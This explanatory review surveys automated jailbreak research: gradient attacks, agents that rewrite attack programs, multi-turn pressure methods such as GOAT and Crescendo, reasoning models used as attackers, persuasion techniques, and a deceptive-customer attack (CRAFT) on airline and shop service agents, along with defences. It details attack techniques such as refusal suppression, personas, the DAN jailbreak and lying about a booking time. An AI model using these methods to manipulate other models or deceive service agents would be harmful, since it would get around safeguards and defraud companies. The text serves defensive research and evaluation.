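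GCG, the best-known gradient-based attack, instead adds a string of tokens (words or word fragments) to the end of a request and uses the target's weights to calculate which substitutions make an agreeable reply more likely. Chao and colleagues gave it about 256,000 queries per request, which took nearly two hours on a powerful graphics processor. PAIR took about half a minute and needed no graphics processor. GCG's string usually looks like gibberish, so a filter for improbable text cut its success rate on Vicuna from 56% to 3%, but cut PAIR's only from 88% to 81%. Gradient-based attacks can still find weaknesses that rewording misses. In the figures that Mehrotra and colleagues cite, GCG succeeded on 54% of requests against Llama 2, and TAP on 4%. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents invented new gradient methods that succeeded on up to 80% of weapons-related requests against an open OpenAI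 safety model, while existing methods reached at most 50%.

### Agents that rewrite the attack program

PAIR and TAP change the prompt but not the human-written program that runs the search. By 2026, researchers were using agents to rewrite that program as well.

Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026), in *AUTORISE*, describe a system built at Microsoft in which a coding agent, Claude Code, edits a single Python file. The file contains the whole attack strategy, including the prompt templates, how often to use each technique, and which technique to try on which target. In each cycle the agent reads the last results, writes down a guess about why the score moved, and changes the file to test that guess. A second program, which the agent may not edit, then runs the strategy for five minutes and scores it. If the score has risen, the change stays. Otherwise the agent restores the old version. The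 score is

S = 0.6 · success + 0.1 · (diversity + novelty + categories + targets).

The success term is the attack success rate. The other terms reward attacks that differ from one another and from those of the last three cycles, and that work across many kinds of harm and many targets. These terms are meant to prevent the mode collapse that occurred in DeepMind's attacker.

The researchers tested whether editing the program itself helps by running three versions of the agent against GPT-4.1 for 30 cycles each. The first could change only numbers, such as how often to use a technique, and averaged a 46% success rate in the later cycles. The second could also add new prompt templates and averaged 64%. The third could rewrite anything in the file and averaged 79%.

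Gautam and colleagues then did two longer runs, one against four mid-range models and one against two that were harder to break, GPT-5.4 and o4-mini. In the first run, the starting techniques were enough, and role-play, hypothetical framing and planted examples produced 90% of the successes. In the second, those techniques stalled at a success rate of 1–2%, and the agent then switched to two others, which produced 97% of the successes. One teaches the target a cipher and then makes the request in that cipher, and the other puts a long series of harmless questions and answers before the request. Researchers had published both ideas by 2024, so the agent may have reproduced them from its training data rather than invented them.

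The researchers saved the best 200 prompts from each run and tried both sets on 11 models. On the five models the agent had not practised on, the first run's set succeeded 40.0% of the time on average, compared with 23.0% for the best older collection. Three-fifths of that 17-point gain comes from GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller version of a model the agent had practised on, and on Kimi K2.5 the new prompts did slightly worse than the old ones. The second run's set averaged 35.7% on the same five models. It reached 12.2% on GPT-5.4, where no older collection exceeded 1.4%. Prompts that had succeeded once against GPT-5.4 worked again only about 29% of the time.

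Both runs together took about 15 hours and cost $116, and more than half of that paid for the judges.

In *AGENTICRED*, Yuan, Nöther and colleagues (2026) have an agent, GPT-5, write whole attack systems from scratch. The agent starts with an archive of two systems the researchers prepared and each system's success rate. In each generation it writes three new systems and tries each on 16 requests. The best of the three is then tested on 50 requests and added to the archive with its score. After ten generations, the best systems succeeded on 96% of requests against Llama 2 7B, 98% against Llama 3 8B and 100% against Qwen3 8B. The best earlier methods had reached 60%, 88% and 83%.

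The researchers then ran the system developed against Llama 2, unchanged, on nine other models, six of which are in the table. X-Teaming is an earlier method in which several agents plan an attack over many turns.

| Target | PAIR | X-Teaming | AgenticRed | AgenticRed's queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 72.5% | 95.5% | 100% | 94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 38.5% | 75.5% | 88% | 221 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 67.9% | 60% | 957 |
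| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13% | 47.5% | 48% | 736 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 93% | 99% | 100% | 46 |
| Qwen3 Max | 50% | 94% | 96% | 167 |

AgenticRed usually beat PAIR by a wide margin and X-Teaming by a narrow one, but on Claude 3.5 Sonnet it came third, behind X-Teaming and another older method, ActorAttack (66.5%). Yuan and colleagues took the older methods' figures from another paper, so the query budgets may differ. PAIR in its original form stops at 90 queries. Outside testers have since run similar searches against current Claude models.

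AgenticRed also depends heavily on the starting systems and language model that people give it. When the researchers removed the stronger of the two starting systems, progress stopped after the second generation. When they replaced GPT-5 with DeepSeek-R1, the agent barely improved on its archive. Mode collapse also reappeared, this time in the design of the attacker, as the new systems resembled one another. All ten generations used attack templates and recombined pieces of earlier prompts, and eight told the target to avoid common refusal phrases. Yuan and colleagues attribute this similarity to the research papers in the agent's training data. A full search took five days and cost between $500 and $1,000, nearly all of it for computing time.

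*Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) argues that such searches record which attacks succeeded without identifying the condition that made them possible, so developers have to fall back on general screening.

### Every attempt depends on the judge's score

In all four methods, the judge's score determines which attacks are kept and when the search stops. A poor judge therefore weakens the search as well as making the final count less accurate. Mehrotra and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 Turbo as TAP's judge, then had GPT-4 grade the results. The success rate against GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 4%. The weaker judge often scored failed attacks as jailbreaks, so the search stopped after an average of 4.4 queries, usually without a real jailbreak.

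Even rare judge errors add up over a long search. Suppose a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless replies as successes, independently each time. Over PAIR's 90 queries, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.99^90, or about 60%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares judges with 6,642 human labels and reports that judge errors inflate the success rates of some popular attacks, especially those that draw many replies. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance.

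Judges can also miss real harm. Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard because it wrongly flagged only 7% of harmless replies as jailbreaks, but it missed 47% of real jailbreaks, so PAIR's true success rates may have been higher than the published ones. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, gave four automated judges the same 596 replies, about 45% of which people had labelled harmful. The error rates Gao reports imply that the judges labelled roughly 53%, 36%, 8% and 3% harmful. The three lowest figures came from small general-purpose models with a short, untuned prompt, so a careful tester could do better. Still, depending on the judge, a tester could have reported that almost none of the replies were harmful or that about half were.

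Gautam and colleagues took more care than most, using three judges from different companies and requiring two to agree. Under their first grading instructions, the judges counted replies that merely discussed a harmful subject as harmful, and people considered only 66.5% of all the replies marked harmful to be so. New instructions raised that share to 91.3%.

Yuan and colleagues asked five people to check 200 of their results, and the checkers confirmed 91% of the successes. They also scored their attacks with a second judge, which grades how specific and convincing an answer is from 0 to 1. Against Llama 2, where the first judge had counted 96% of attacks as successes, the average grade was 0.58. The best older method in their comparison averaged only 0.12, but a grade of 0.58 still suggests that many of the successes were rather weak answers.

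## GOAT and reasoning models that apply pressure over a whole conversation

PAIR and TAP put each new prompt to a target that has no memory of the last one. A person using a chatbot usually keeps the same conversation going, which gives an attacker more to work with. Call the attacker's messages p₁, p₂ and so on, and the target's replies r₁, r₂ and so on. PAIR's target draws each reply from a distribution that depends only on the latest prompt, P(rₖ | pₖ). In a conversation the distribution is

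P(rₖ | p₁, r₁, …, pₖ₋₁, rₖ₋₁, pₖ).

The attacker writes the prompts (p) and can influence the responses (r) by asking questions the target is willing to answer. By the fifth turn, the target's own helpful answers on the subject may make up much of the text it is continuing. A request that the target would have refused at the start is then only a small step beyond what it has already provided.

The best-known attack of this kind is Crescendo, which Microsoft researchers published in 2024. It opens with a harmless question, often about history, then asks for slightly more with each message. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) points out that no single message has to look unsafe. A filter that reads one message at a time may therefore find nothing to block. *THRD* (2026) describes the process as a build-up of partial compliance and attributes the weakness to safety mechanisms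 designed mainly for single messages.

In tests for *MultiBreak* (2026), prompts that looked harmless alone became effective attacks inside a dialogue, and the success rate rose with the number of turns. *AMT-X* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which people, given several turns, succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that automated single-message attacks had beaten less than 10% of the time. The extra turns can't explain the whole gap, because the experiment also replaced programs with skilled people.

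### GOAT gives an ordinary model seven techniques

Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT*, describe an attacker built at Meta to imitate those people. GOAT stands for Generative Offensive Agent Tester. Its attacker is a general-purpose language model that Meta had trained to be helpful even when a request bordered on harmful, but not to attack other models. It learns how to attack from its instructions, which name, define and illustrate seven techniques:

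- Response priming dictates how the reply should begin, since a reply that begins agreeably tends to continue that way.
- Refusal suppression tells the target not to use the usual phrases of a refusal.
- Topic splitting hides the forbidden request among harmless ones.
- Dual response asks for a safe answer and an unsafe one together.
- Opposite intent asks for a safe answer, then for its reverse.
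- Hypotheticals move the request into an imagined situation.
- Persona modification gives the target a character to play.

On each turn, the attacker writes an observation about the target's last reply, then a thought about how close the conversation is to the goal, then a strategy, and finally the next message, which is the only part the target sees.

```
for each goal:
    hold 10 separate conversations:
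        notes = techniques and goal
        dialogue = empty
        repeat up to 5 times:
            observation, thought, strategy, message = attacker(notes)
            reply = target(dialogue + message)
            add message and reply to dialogue
            add all five items to notes
    the goal counts as a success if the judge finds
    any reply in any of the 10 conversations unsafe
```

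In one conversation, the attacker's goal was to get a poem glorifying the Nazi party. It opened with a persona and an imagined situation, and avoided alarming words. GPT-3.5 wrote a poem that included moral doubts. The attacker noted the doubts in its observation and changed the imagined situation to exclude them, and the next poem had none.

Pavlova and colleagues used 100 forbidden requests from a public benchmark, with Llama 3 70B as the judge. They report ASR@10, the share of requests for which at least one of ten conversations contained an unsafe reply. The 2025 conference version of *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* has newer figures and adds larger target models.

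| Target | ASR@10, 2024 version | ASR@10, 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 85% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | – | 91% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 88% | – |
| GPT-4o | – | 94% |

Ten conversations of five turns give the attacker up to 50 replies per goal. If the ten conversations on a goal are independent, an ASR@10 of 96% means that a single conversation succeeded at least 28% of the time on average (1 − 0.72^10 is about 0.96). The true figure may be much higher, but ASR@10 alone isn't enough to determine it. The judge also has up to 50 chances per goal to flag a safe reply by mistake.

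The attacker's success rate rose clearly with the number of turns against both Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4. Part of that rise must come from repetition, since each turn is another attempt. The attacker also changed its methods. In successful conversations with Llama 3.1 8B, it nearly always opened with a hypothetical, but by the last turn it used its techniques more evenly.

GOAT beat Crescendo on every target when both used the same attacker model and could send at most five messages. The limit favored GOAT, because Crescendo escalates slowly and needs more turns to reach its best results. Pavlova and colleagues chose the limit so that a conversation would fit into the short context window of Llama 2, the oldest target.

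### Reasoning models as attackers

GOAT's instructions make an ordinary model think before it writes. Reasoning models are trained to do this, at length, in a scratchpad the target doesn't see. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) gave four reasoning models a page of instructions each and let them talk to nine target models.

The researchers had Grok 3 generate 70 harmful requests, ten in each of seven areas such as cybercrime, poison and weapons, and checked them by hand. Each request went into the attacker's instructions, and the target never received it word for word. Every conversation began with "Hi!" and lasted ten turns, which produced 25,200 replies. Three models (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3) scored each reply from 0 to 5, where 5 meant detailed instructions that a layperson could follow. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also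 an attacker and a target. The researchers scored 100 replies, and their averages closely matched the judges', although the judges agreed only moderately with one another on the exact score.

The study's best-known figure is a success rate of 97.14%, or 68 of the 70 requests. A request counted as a success if any of the 36 pairs of attacker and target produced a 5 at any point, so each request had 360 chances. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how often a single conversation with one model would succeed. The share of individual replies that scored 5 ranged from 2.3% for drugs to 7.9% for cybercrime.

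The figures for each attacker are more informative, though they too take the best result over nine targets.

| Attacker | Requests that reached 5 on any target | Average score of all replies | Refusals, of 6,300 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | 1.85 | 1,236 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 87% | 2.19 | 1,014 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | 1.70 | 801 |
| Qwen3 235B | 13% | 0.55 | 2,003 |

Targets varied even more. With the best result over four attackers, DeepSeek-V3 gave a top-scoring answer to 90% of the requests, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 30B to 71%, GPT-4o to 61%, o4-mini to 34% and Llama 3.1 70B to 33%. Claude 4 Sonnet did so for 3%, or two requests, and refused in half of all its replies. (Grok 3 and Llama 4 Maverick were the other two targets.)

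In a 2025 preprint of the study, Hagendorff and colleagues report results for each attacker-target pair, averaging the highest score in each conversation over the 70 requests. DeepSeek-R1, Grok 3 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash often averaged above 4.5 against GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Qwen3 235B rarely got above 2 against any target, and Claude 4 Sonnet resisted all four attackers well.

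The attackers differed partly in persistence. Once a target gave in, Grok 3 Mini kept asking for more detail, so its scores stayed high to the end. Gemini 2.5 Flash often thanked the target and stopped. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes recognised that it had succeeded and then withdrew on ethical grounds. Qwen3 235B often revealed its plan to the target, against its instructions, or confused its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak.

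The attackers used flattery or friendliness in 85% of their messages, an educational or research pretext in 69%, a hypothetical in 66% and dense technical jargon in 44%. Their instructions suggested flattery, educational pretexts and hypotheticals, along with gradual escalation and ways to answer a refusal, and the researchers saw "little additional creativity". The instructions didn't suggest jargon, so it's the tactic the models are most likely to have added themselves. When the instructions contained only a brief order to jailbreak the target, the attack didn't seem to work at all. The paper calls these models fully autonomous, and they did conduct the conversations themselves, but much of their method came from instructions people had written.

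### Does better reasoning make a better attacker?

Hagendorff and colleagues argue that reasoning makes models better attackers, and warn of an "alignment regression" in which each generation of models can undo the safeguards of earlier ones. To test the role of reasoning, they gave the same instructions to DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason at length before it answers, and ran it on ten of the requests. Its targets' replies averaged 0.885, and only four of 900 scored 5. DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built from the same base model, averaged 1.845 on the full set. This is decent evidence that reasoning helped R1, but Qwen3 235B also reasons and averaged 0.55, less than DeepSeek-V3. Long reasoning doesn't guarantee that an attacker will stay in its role and avoid revealing its plan, and it has to do both.

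*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger comparison, with more than 600 pairs of attacker and target, and it looks at general ability instead of reasoning alone. The researchers first trained their attackers not to refuse, so that unwillingness wouldn't be mistaken for lack of skill. An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning.

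Against a particular target, what mattered was the gap between the two models. If a is the attacker's share of correct answers on the exam and t is the target's, the researchers define the gap as

δ = log(a / (1 − a)) − log(t / (1 − t)),

and their typical fitted curve is

log(ASR / (1 − ASR)) = 1.73δ − 0.79.

Here ASR is the share of requests on which the strongest of four attack methods succeeded, with up to 25 tries each. When the attacker and target are equally able, δ = 0 and the success rate is 31%. An attacker that scores 80% on the exam would succeed on 68% of requests against a target that scores 62%. With the roles reversed, the rate drops to 9%. A developer can also make a target harder to break than its exam score predicts. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than predicted, probably because Meta had trained them unusually hard to refuse.

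Attacker models' success correlated more strongly with their scores in social-science subjects such as psychology than with their scores in science and engineering. The researchers suspect that good attackers draw on the same understanding of people that helps with a psychology exam. This is only a correlation, and capable models do well in every subject.

Three of the four attack methods, including PAIR and TAP, use single messages, so the curve is only indirect evidence about conversations. The fourth, Crescendo, did worse than PAIR and TAP overall when given the same number of queries, but better on the more robust targets. Panfilov and colleagues think Crescendo's strong original results owed a lot to using GPT-4 as the attacker.

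The strongest evidence that an attacker's success depends on more than general ability comes from Microsoft's *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which used reinforcement learning to train small models as attackers. In conversations, the attacker received each reply before writing its next message. Each turn earned its own reward, so training could credit the specific message that made an attack succeed. The table gives success rates against GPT-4.1.

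| Attacker | One message | Up to five turns |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, before training | 15.8% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, after training | 72.5% | 90.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, before training | 23.3% | 59.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, after training | 79.1% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with refusals removed | 14.1% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4o with refusals removed | – | 11.6% |

Before training, the larger Qwen model was the better attacker, as Panfilov and colleagues would predict, and it gained more from the extra turns. After training, the larger and smaller Qwen models did equally well over five turns. The uncensored GPT-4o is far more capable than either, but it succeeded on only 11.6% of requests, or 45.8% when it followed Crescendo's instructions. An attacker clearly needs more than willingness to attack, and extra turns help little if it can't use them effectively.

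Bullwinkel and colleagues also trained a reasoning model, Qwen3.5 9B, on single-message attacks. Before training, it never succeeded, largely because its reasoning led it to recognise the task and hold back. After training, its success rate was 79.1%, the same as that of the 14B model without long reasoning. Better reasoning can help or hinder an attacker, and in these experiments training for the task made more difference. However, the training also led to mode collapse, with the attackers settling on a narrow set of pretexts.

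### Which kinds of persuasion work

Hagendorff and colleagues counted how often their attackers flattered a target, but not how often the flattery worked. In an earlier paper, *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (2024), Zeng, Lin and colleagues were the first to systematically test persuasion techniques one by one. They collected 40 techniques from psychology, marketing and other fields, including logical appeal, expert endorsement, compliments, time pressure, threats and false promises. They trained a copy of GPT-3.5 to rewrite any request using a chosen technique.

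The first experiment tested 33,600 rewritten requests on GPT-3.5, covering 14 kinds of harm. GPT-4 judged the answers, and only the highest harm score counted as a success. GPT-3.5 blocked all the requests in their plain form. Logical appeal and authority endorsement were among the best techniques, succeeding more than 60% of the time for some kinds of harm, while threats did poorly. The best technique depended on the subject, so a developer can't solve the problem by blocking a few techniques. Logical appeal, for example, worked well for unlicensed legal advice but less well for political campaigning, where appeals to negative emotions did better.

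In the second experiment, the researchers retrained the rewriting model on 230 successful prompts and tried all 40 techniques on each of 50 requests, up to ten times. This succeeded on at least 92% of requests against Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Three rounds of all 40 techniques never succeeded against two early Claude models.

Zeng and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be easier to persuade because they understand persuasion better, but their evidence is thin. After three rounds, their attack's success rate was 88% for GPT-4 and 86% for GPT-3.5, a difference of one request in 50. Panfilov and colleagues later found the opposite trend across most of their 29 targets.

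Every attack in the study was a single message, which is a poor test of techniques that need time, such as "foot in the door", where the attacker gets agreement to something small before asking for something large. *PsychJail* (2026) uses reinforcement learning over whole conversations to train an attacker to choose its next persuasion technique based on the target's last reply.

### Results on the models of 2026

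Spreading an attack over several turns still seems to help against more recent targets. In the figures Yuan and colleagues collected for AgenticRed, the multi-turn method X-Teaming did far better than PAIR against GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, though the extra turns may not explain the whole gap.

However, a success in a multi-turn test isn't always due to the conversation. *ADVERSA* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 in five conversations each with an attacker model. The attacker succeeded twice with Claude and once with each of the others. Three of those four successes came on the first message, which used a plausible professional or academic pretext. In the fourth, GPT-5.2 refused at first, then gave in when the attacker reframed the request. Fifteen conversations are too few to rank the models.

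The attacker can also distort the results by refusing to attack. In a medical test, *MultiTurnPSB* (2026), a Claude Sonnet attacker declined to write an attack in 8% of 466 conversations at the second turn, 32% at the third and 54% at the fourth. The program passed these refusals to the target as if a user had written them, and the target's sensible answers then counted as evidence of safety. Unless testers check for such refusals, a target can appear to grow safer over a conversation because the attacker has stopped attacking.

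*MT-JailBench* (2026) compares multi-turn attacks under fixed conditions, with the same limits on turns and retries. It reports that success rates still varied substantially depending on the judge, because judges disagree about when partial progress counts as success. CrescendoX, an attack assembled from parts of existing ones, beat those attacks on 19 of 21 targets. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, avoids comparing published multi-turn success rates. It recommends that testers report the maximum number of turns, whether they reset the conversation between attempts, and whether success requires one harmful reply or a completed harmful task.

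### Defences against conversational pressure

Zeng and colleagues tried several defences against their persuasive messages. The last column of the table is GPT-4's score out of 10 on a general helpfulness test.

| Defence | Success on Llama 2 | Success on GPT-3.5 | Success on GPT-4 | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 94% | 92% | 8.97 |
| Paraphrase each message | 34% | 58% | 60% | 7.99 |
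| System prompt that says to resist persuasion | 30% | 12% | 38% | 8.85 |
| Summarise each message first | 22% | 42% | 46% | 6.51 |
| The same, with a specially trained summariser | 2% | 4% | 2% | 6.65 |

The trained summariser removes the persuasion and passes on the bare request, which the target then recognises and refuses. It also removes much of what honest users need, which is why helpfulness falls so much. For GPT-3.5, the system prompt is the better trade-off. All these results come from replaying prompts the researchers had already generated, so an attacker that adapted to the defence might do better. Summarising one message at a time also wouldn't help much against Crescendo, where each message may be harmless even with the persuasion removed.

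Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a defender alongside their attackers. With the 14B attacker as its opponent, the attack success rate on one standard set of harmful requests fell from 18.8% to 4.7%, but on a collection of older role-play jailbreaks it fell only from 39% to 24%. The defender's compliance with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones also fell, from 99% to 89% on one test and from 96% to 94% on another. The attackers in this training sent single messages, so the results don't show whether the defender would resist pressure over a whole conversation.

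Hagendorff and colleagues tested a defence in full conversations. They added a fixed instruction to the end of every message the target received, telling it to refuse firmly if any earlier message had asked for something harmful or moved towards it. This makes the target judge the whole conversation, where Crescendo-style attacks are most visible. With DeepSeek-R1 as the attacker, only five of 900 messages led to a top-scoring answer, and the average peak score fell from 4.0 to 2.6. The test covered ten requests, and the researchers didn't measure how often the instruction made targets refuse honest users, such as a nurse whose questions about overdoses could look much like an escalating attack.

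## CRAFT's dishonest customer against a company's service agent

An airline's service agent has to be able to cancel tickets, and a shop's has to be able to issue refunds. A dishonest customer therefore only has to talk the agent into using one of these ordinary powers when the company's rules forbid it. At IBM Research, Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, built an attacker for this situation. Their system, CRAFT, plays a customer who wants something the rules don't allow and is willing to lie to get it. (OpenAI's GPT-Red has since attacked a similar target, an agent that runs a vending machine.)

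### A simulated airline and shop

The setting comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a simulation by the company Sierra of customer service at an airline and a shop. The airline has 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, and the shop has 500 customers and 1,000 orders. The agent has a written policy and a set of tools, which are small programs that read or change the airline's or shop's database. A language model plays the customer from a script that the agent can't see, and the customer can't see the agent's tool calls.

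*How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) explains that the agent's system prompt contains the whole policy word for word. The tools enforce only part of it. They reject a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile, but the flight booking tool accepts any number of paid bags the agent enters, even though the free allowance depends on the customer's membership and cabin. When the tools don't check a rule, the only protection is the agent's own reading of the policy.

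At the end of a conversation, a program compares the database with the one correct final state and checks that the agent gave the customer any information the task required. This avoids the unreliable judges described in earlier sections, but an agent can still get full marks after breaking the policy, for example by making the right change without first asking the customer to confirm.

Simulated customers also tend to be too cooperative, which *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) calls "benevolence bias". τ-break, IBM's adversarial version of the benchmark, keeps some of the tasks and replaces the cooperative customer with an attacker. According to the notes to IBM's public code, τ-break also changes the correct final states so that the score measures security, and adds shop rules designed to create violations. The new rules were probably necessary because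 the shop's tools already refuse many forbidden actions.

### Four agents behind one customer

CRAFT divides the attacker's work among four agents:

1. The first reads the company's policy and picks out the rules that bear on what the customer wants.
2. The second plans the deception, including which facts to misstate and how to present the request.
3. The third lists what the customer should avoid saying, because it would remind the service agent of a rule or reveal that the customer doesn't qualify.
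4. The fourth talks to the service agent, follows the advice of the other three and adapts to the replies.

Meta's GOAT also planned before each message, but it had the same seven techniques for every target, while CRAFT bases its plan on the target's own rules.

Take a customer who wants to cancel a flight. Leaving aside trips that have already begun, τ-bench's airline allows this in four cases.

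| The customer may cancel if | Where the agent can check |
|---|---|
| The booking is less than 24 hours old | Booking time in the reservation |
| The airline has cancelled the flight | Flight status |
| The ticket is in business class | Cabin in the reservation |
| The customer has insurance and is ill, or the weather is bad | Insurance is in the reservation, but illness is only the customer's word |

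This invented attack follows CRAFT's division of labour. The customer bought an economy ticket three days ago, without insurance, and has changed her mind about the trip. The first agent finds that she meets none of the conditions for cancellation. The second chooses the 24-hour rule as the easiest to fake and has her say that she booked last night. The third tells her not to mention the real date or her change of plans, and not to ask whether the ticket is refundable, since that question would prompt the service agent to check the policy. The fourth gives the correct name and reservation number, mentions the false booking time in passing and asks for the cancellation.

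The service agent opens the reservation, which contains the real booking time. It should compare that time with the customer's claim, but instead it calls the cancellation tool, which checks only that the reservation exists before cancelling it. Nothing in the transcript looks wrong, because the agent applied a real rule to the false booking time the customer gave.

### Why it helps to know the policy

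A customer who hasn't read the policy has to guess which argument will work. She might plead hardship, which the policy doesn't accept as a reason, and so reveal that she doesn't qualify. An attacker that knows the policy can choose the one false statement that would make the request legitimate if it were true, and leave out everything that counts against the request.

Nakash and colleagues found that CRAFT outperformed three attacks that don't use the policy: emotional manipulation, insistent and coercive demands, and a generic jailbreak called DAN ("do anything now"), in which the attacker tells the model that its rules no longer apply. All three push the agent to break a rule that it can see applies, whereas CRAFT can persuade the agent that it is following the rule.

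Customers can often read a company's refund rules, but they rarely see the agent's full instructions. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, therefore hides the policy from the attacker. It has 17 scenarios set in a simulated shop, such as getting a refund onto a new gift card sent to an outside email address, each in nine versions with different names and orders. The attacker model, GPT-5.6 Sol, received a story, a character and a list of tactics to try in turn as the agent resisted. The researchers also ran the scenarios with no suggested tactics and with three general methods: logical appeal, Crescendo, and "foot in the door", which asks for small commitments first. The table gives the share of conversations in which the agent failed.

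| Target | No tactics | Logical appeal | Crescendo | Foot in the door | TACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 12% | 14% | 12% | 14% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20% | 19% | 21% | 24% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22% | 21% | 16% | 22% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17% | 13% | 18% | 25% | 42% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 29% | 29% | 25% | 31% | 47% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 23% | 31% | 29% | 35% | 48% |

On average, logical appeal and Crescendo did no better than an attacker given no set strategy (about 20% to 21% each), while the tailored stories nearly doubled the failure rate, to 39%. As in the IBM result, specific lies worked better than general persuasion. The result also shows that an attacker can do a lot of damage without reading the policy. However, the people who wrote the stories knew exactly what the shop's policy would forbid, so the attack still used some inside knowledge.

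These rates overstate how often the fraud worked. In many scenarios, the customer runs out of tactics and then asks for something she is entitled to. The agent is also counted as failing if it has become too suspicious to help her.

Hashemi Rad and colleagues also had the customer begin with an honest, unrelated request. For example, she might ask the agent to let a registered person collect an order, and then try to move a gift-card balance to a new email address. This raised the average failure rate from 39% to 56%, with increases for all six models. The researchers attribute the rise to trust built up by the first request. Conversation length doesn't seem to explain it, since splitting the ordinary attack into more turns had a much smaller effect on the two models they checked.

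Banks face the same threat with more money at stake. *FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) tested four agents in a simulated bank against 107 frauds, and they withstood between 49% and 65%. All four were worst at spotting money mules, people who move stolen money through their own accounts, and stopped only one or two of nine such attempts. Each agent faced each fraud only once, and a small language model both played the fraudster and graded the result, so the agents' ranking could easily change. In the main runs, the agents also received the relevant rules. When Gemini 3.6 Flash had to find the rules itself among 698 documents, the share of frauds it withstood fell from 65% to 51%.

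### Defences written into the prompt

Nakash and colleagues tried three defences, all changes to the agent's prompt. These changes gave some protection but not enough. Partial protection helps little against this kind of attack, since a customer who gets a refusal can start a new chat.

Repeating the rules doesn't seem to help much either. Hashemi Rad and colleagues sent GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash the full policy again after an honest request, just before the attack. The two models failed 51.3% of the time with the reminder and 50.4% without it.

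*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) gives a convincing reason for this, at least for customers who lie about facts. In the cancellation example, the agent has the correct 24-hour rule but the wrong booking time, and repeating the rule won't correct the booking time.

### Checks in software before a tool runs

The alternative is to put the rule into ordinary code between the agent and its tools. The agent can still propose any action, but the code looks up the relevant records first and decides whether the action goes ahead. For the cancellation rules above, a check might look like this:

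```
before cancel(reservation) runs:
    record = look up reservation in database
    if any flight in record has already flown:      reject
    if record is less than 24 hours old:            allow
    if the airline has cancelled the flight:        allow
    if cabin is business:                           allow
    if record shows insurance and reason qualifies: allow
    otherwise:                                      reject, and tell the agent why
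```

The customer's claim about last night appears nowhere in this code. Reddy and colleagues tested a check of this kind on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. τ²-bench adds a telecoms company and, according to *MAD-OPD* (2026), more than 75 corrections to the airline and shop tasks. In one airline task, a customer lies about a time to get a cancellation. Agents handled it correctly in all 16 runs with the check, and in at most one of 16 without it.

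Most customers in τ²-bench are honest, so the rest of the benchmark mainly measures the agent's own mistakes. Adding four checks raised the share of airline tasks that GPT-4o mini completed from 29.6% to 42.0%. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, though the researchers didn't repeat that experiment. Without the checks, 78% of GPT-4o mini's failures produced no error message, so the airline would have had no sign that anything was wrong. Similar checks didn't improve results on the shop tasks, where the tools already refuse many forbidden changes.

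The code can be wrong too. The cancellation check was right all 161 times it blocked a call, but a check on baggage was right only 2 times out of 42 and would have frustrated many honest passengers.

In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a language model turn the written policy into coded rules, choosing from a fixed list of conditions. From the sentence that basic-economy flights cannot be modified, it produced a rule that blocks the flight-change tool whenever the reservation is in basic economy. It translated other sentences badly. A rule that the agent must identify the customer before doing anything blocked the tools that identify customers, so no conversation could have proceeded. In the telecoms domain, a rule meant to allow payment requests only for overdue bills was reversed, and would have refused 47 of 49 requests in successful conversations.

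Yu and colleagues caught the first kind of error by comparing each rule with the list of tools, and the second by replaying old conversations. With the surviving rules enforced, the share of the agent's database changes that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. The airline's starting figure depends on a strict reading of the rule about asking customers to confirm; on a looser reading it was 36.8%, still far too high for a real airline.

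Blocking calls can have little effect on how much legitimate work the agent finishes. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), another system tested on τ²-bench, agents completed 72.7% of tasks without checks and 70.9% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. When the system blocked a call without explaining why, the figure dropped to 68.9%, so giving the agent a reason is worthwhile.

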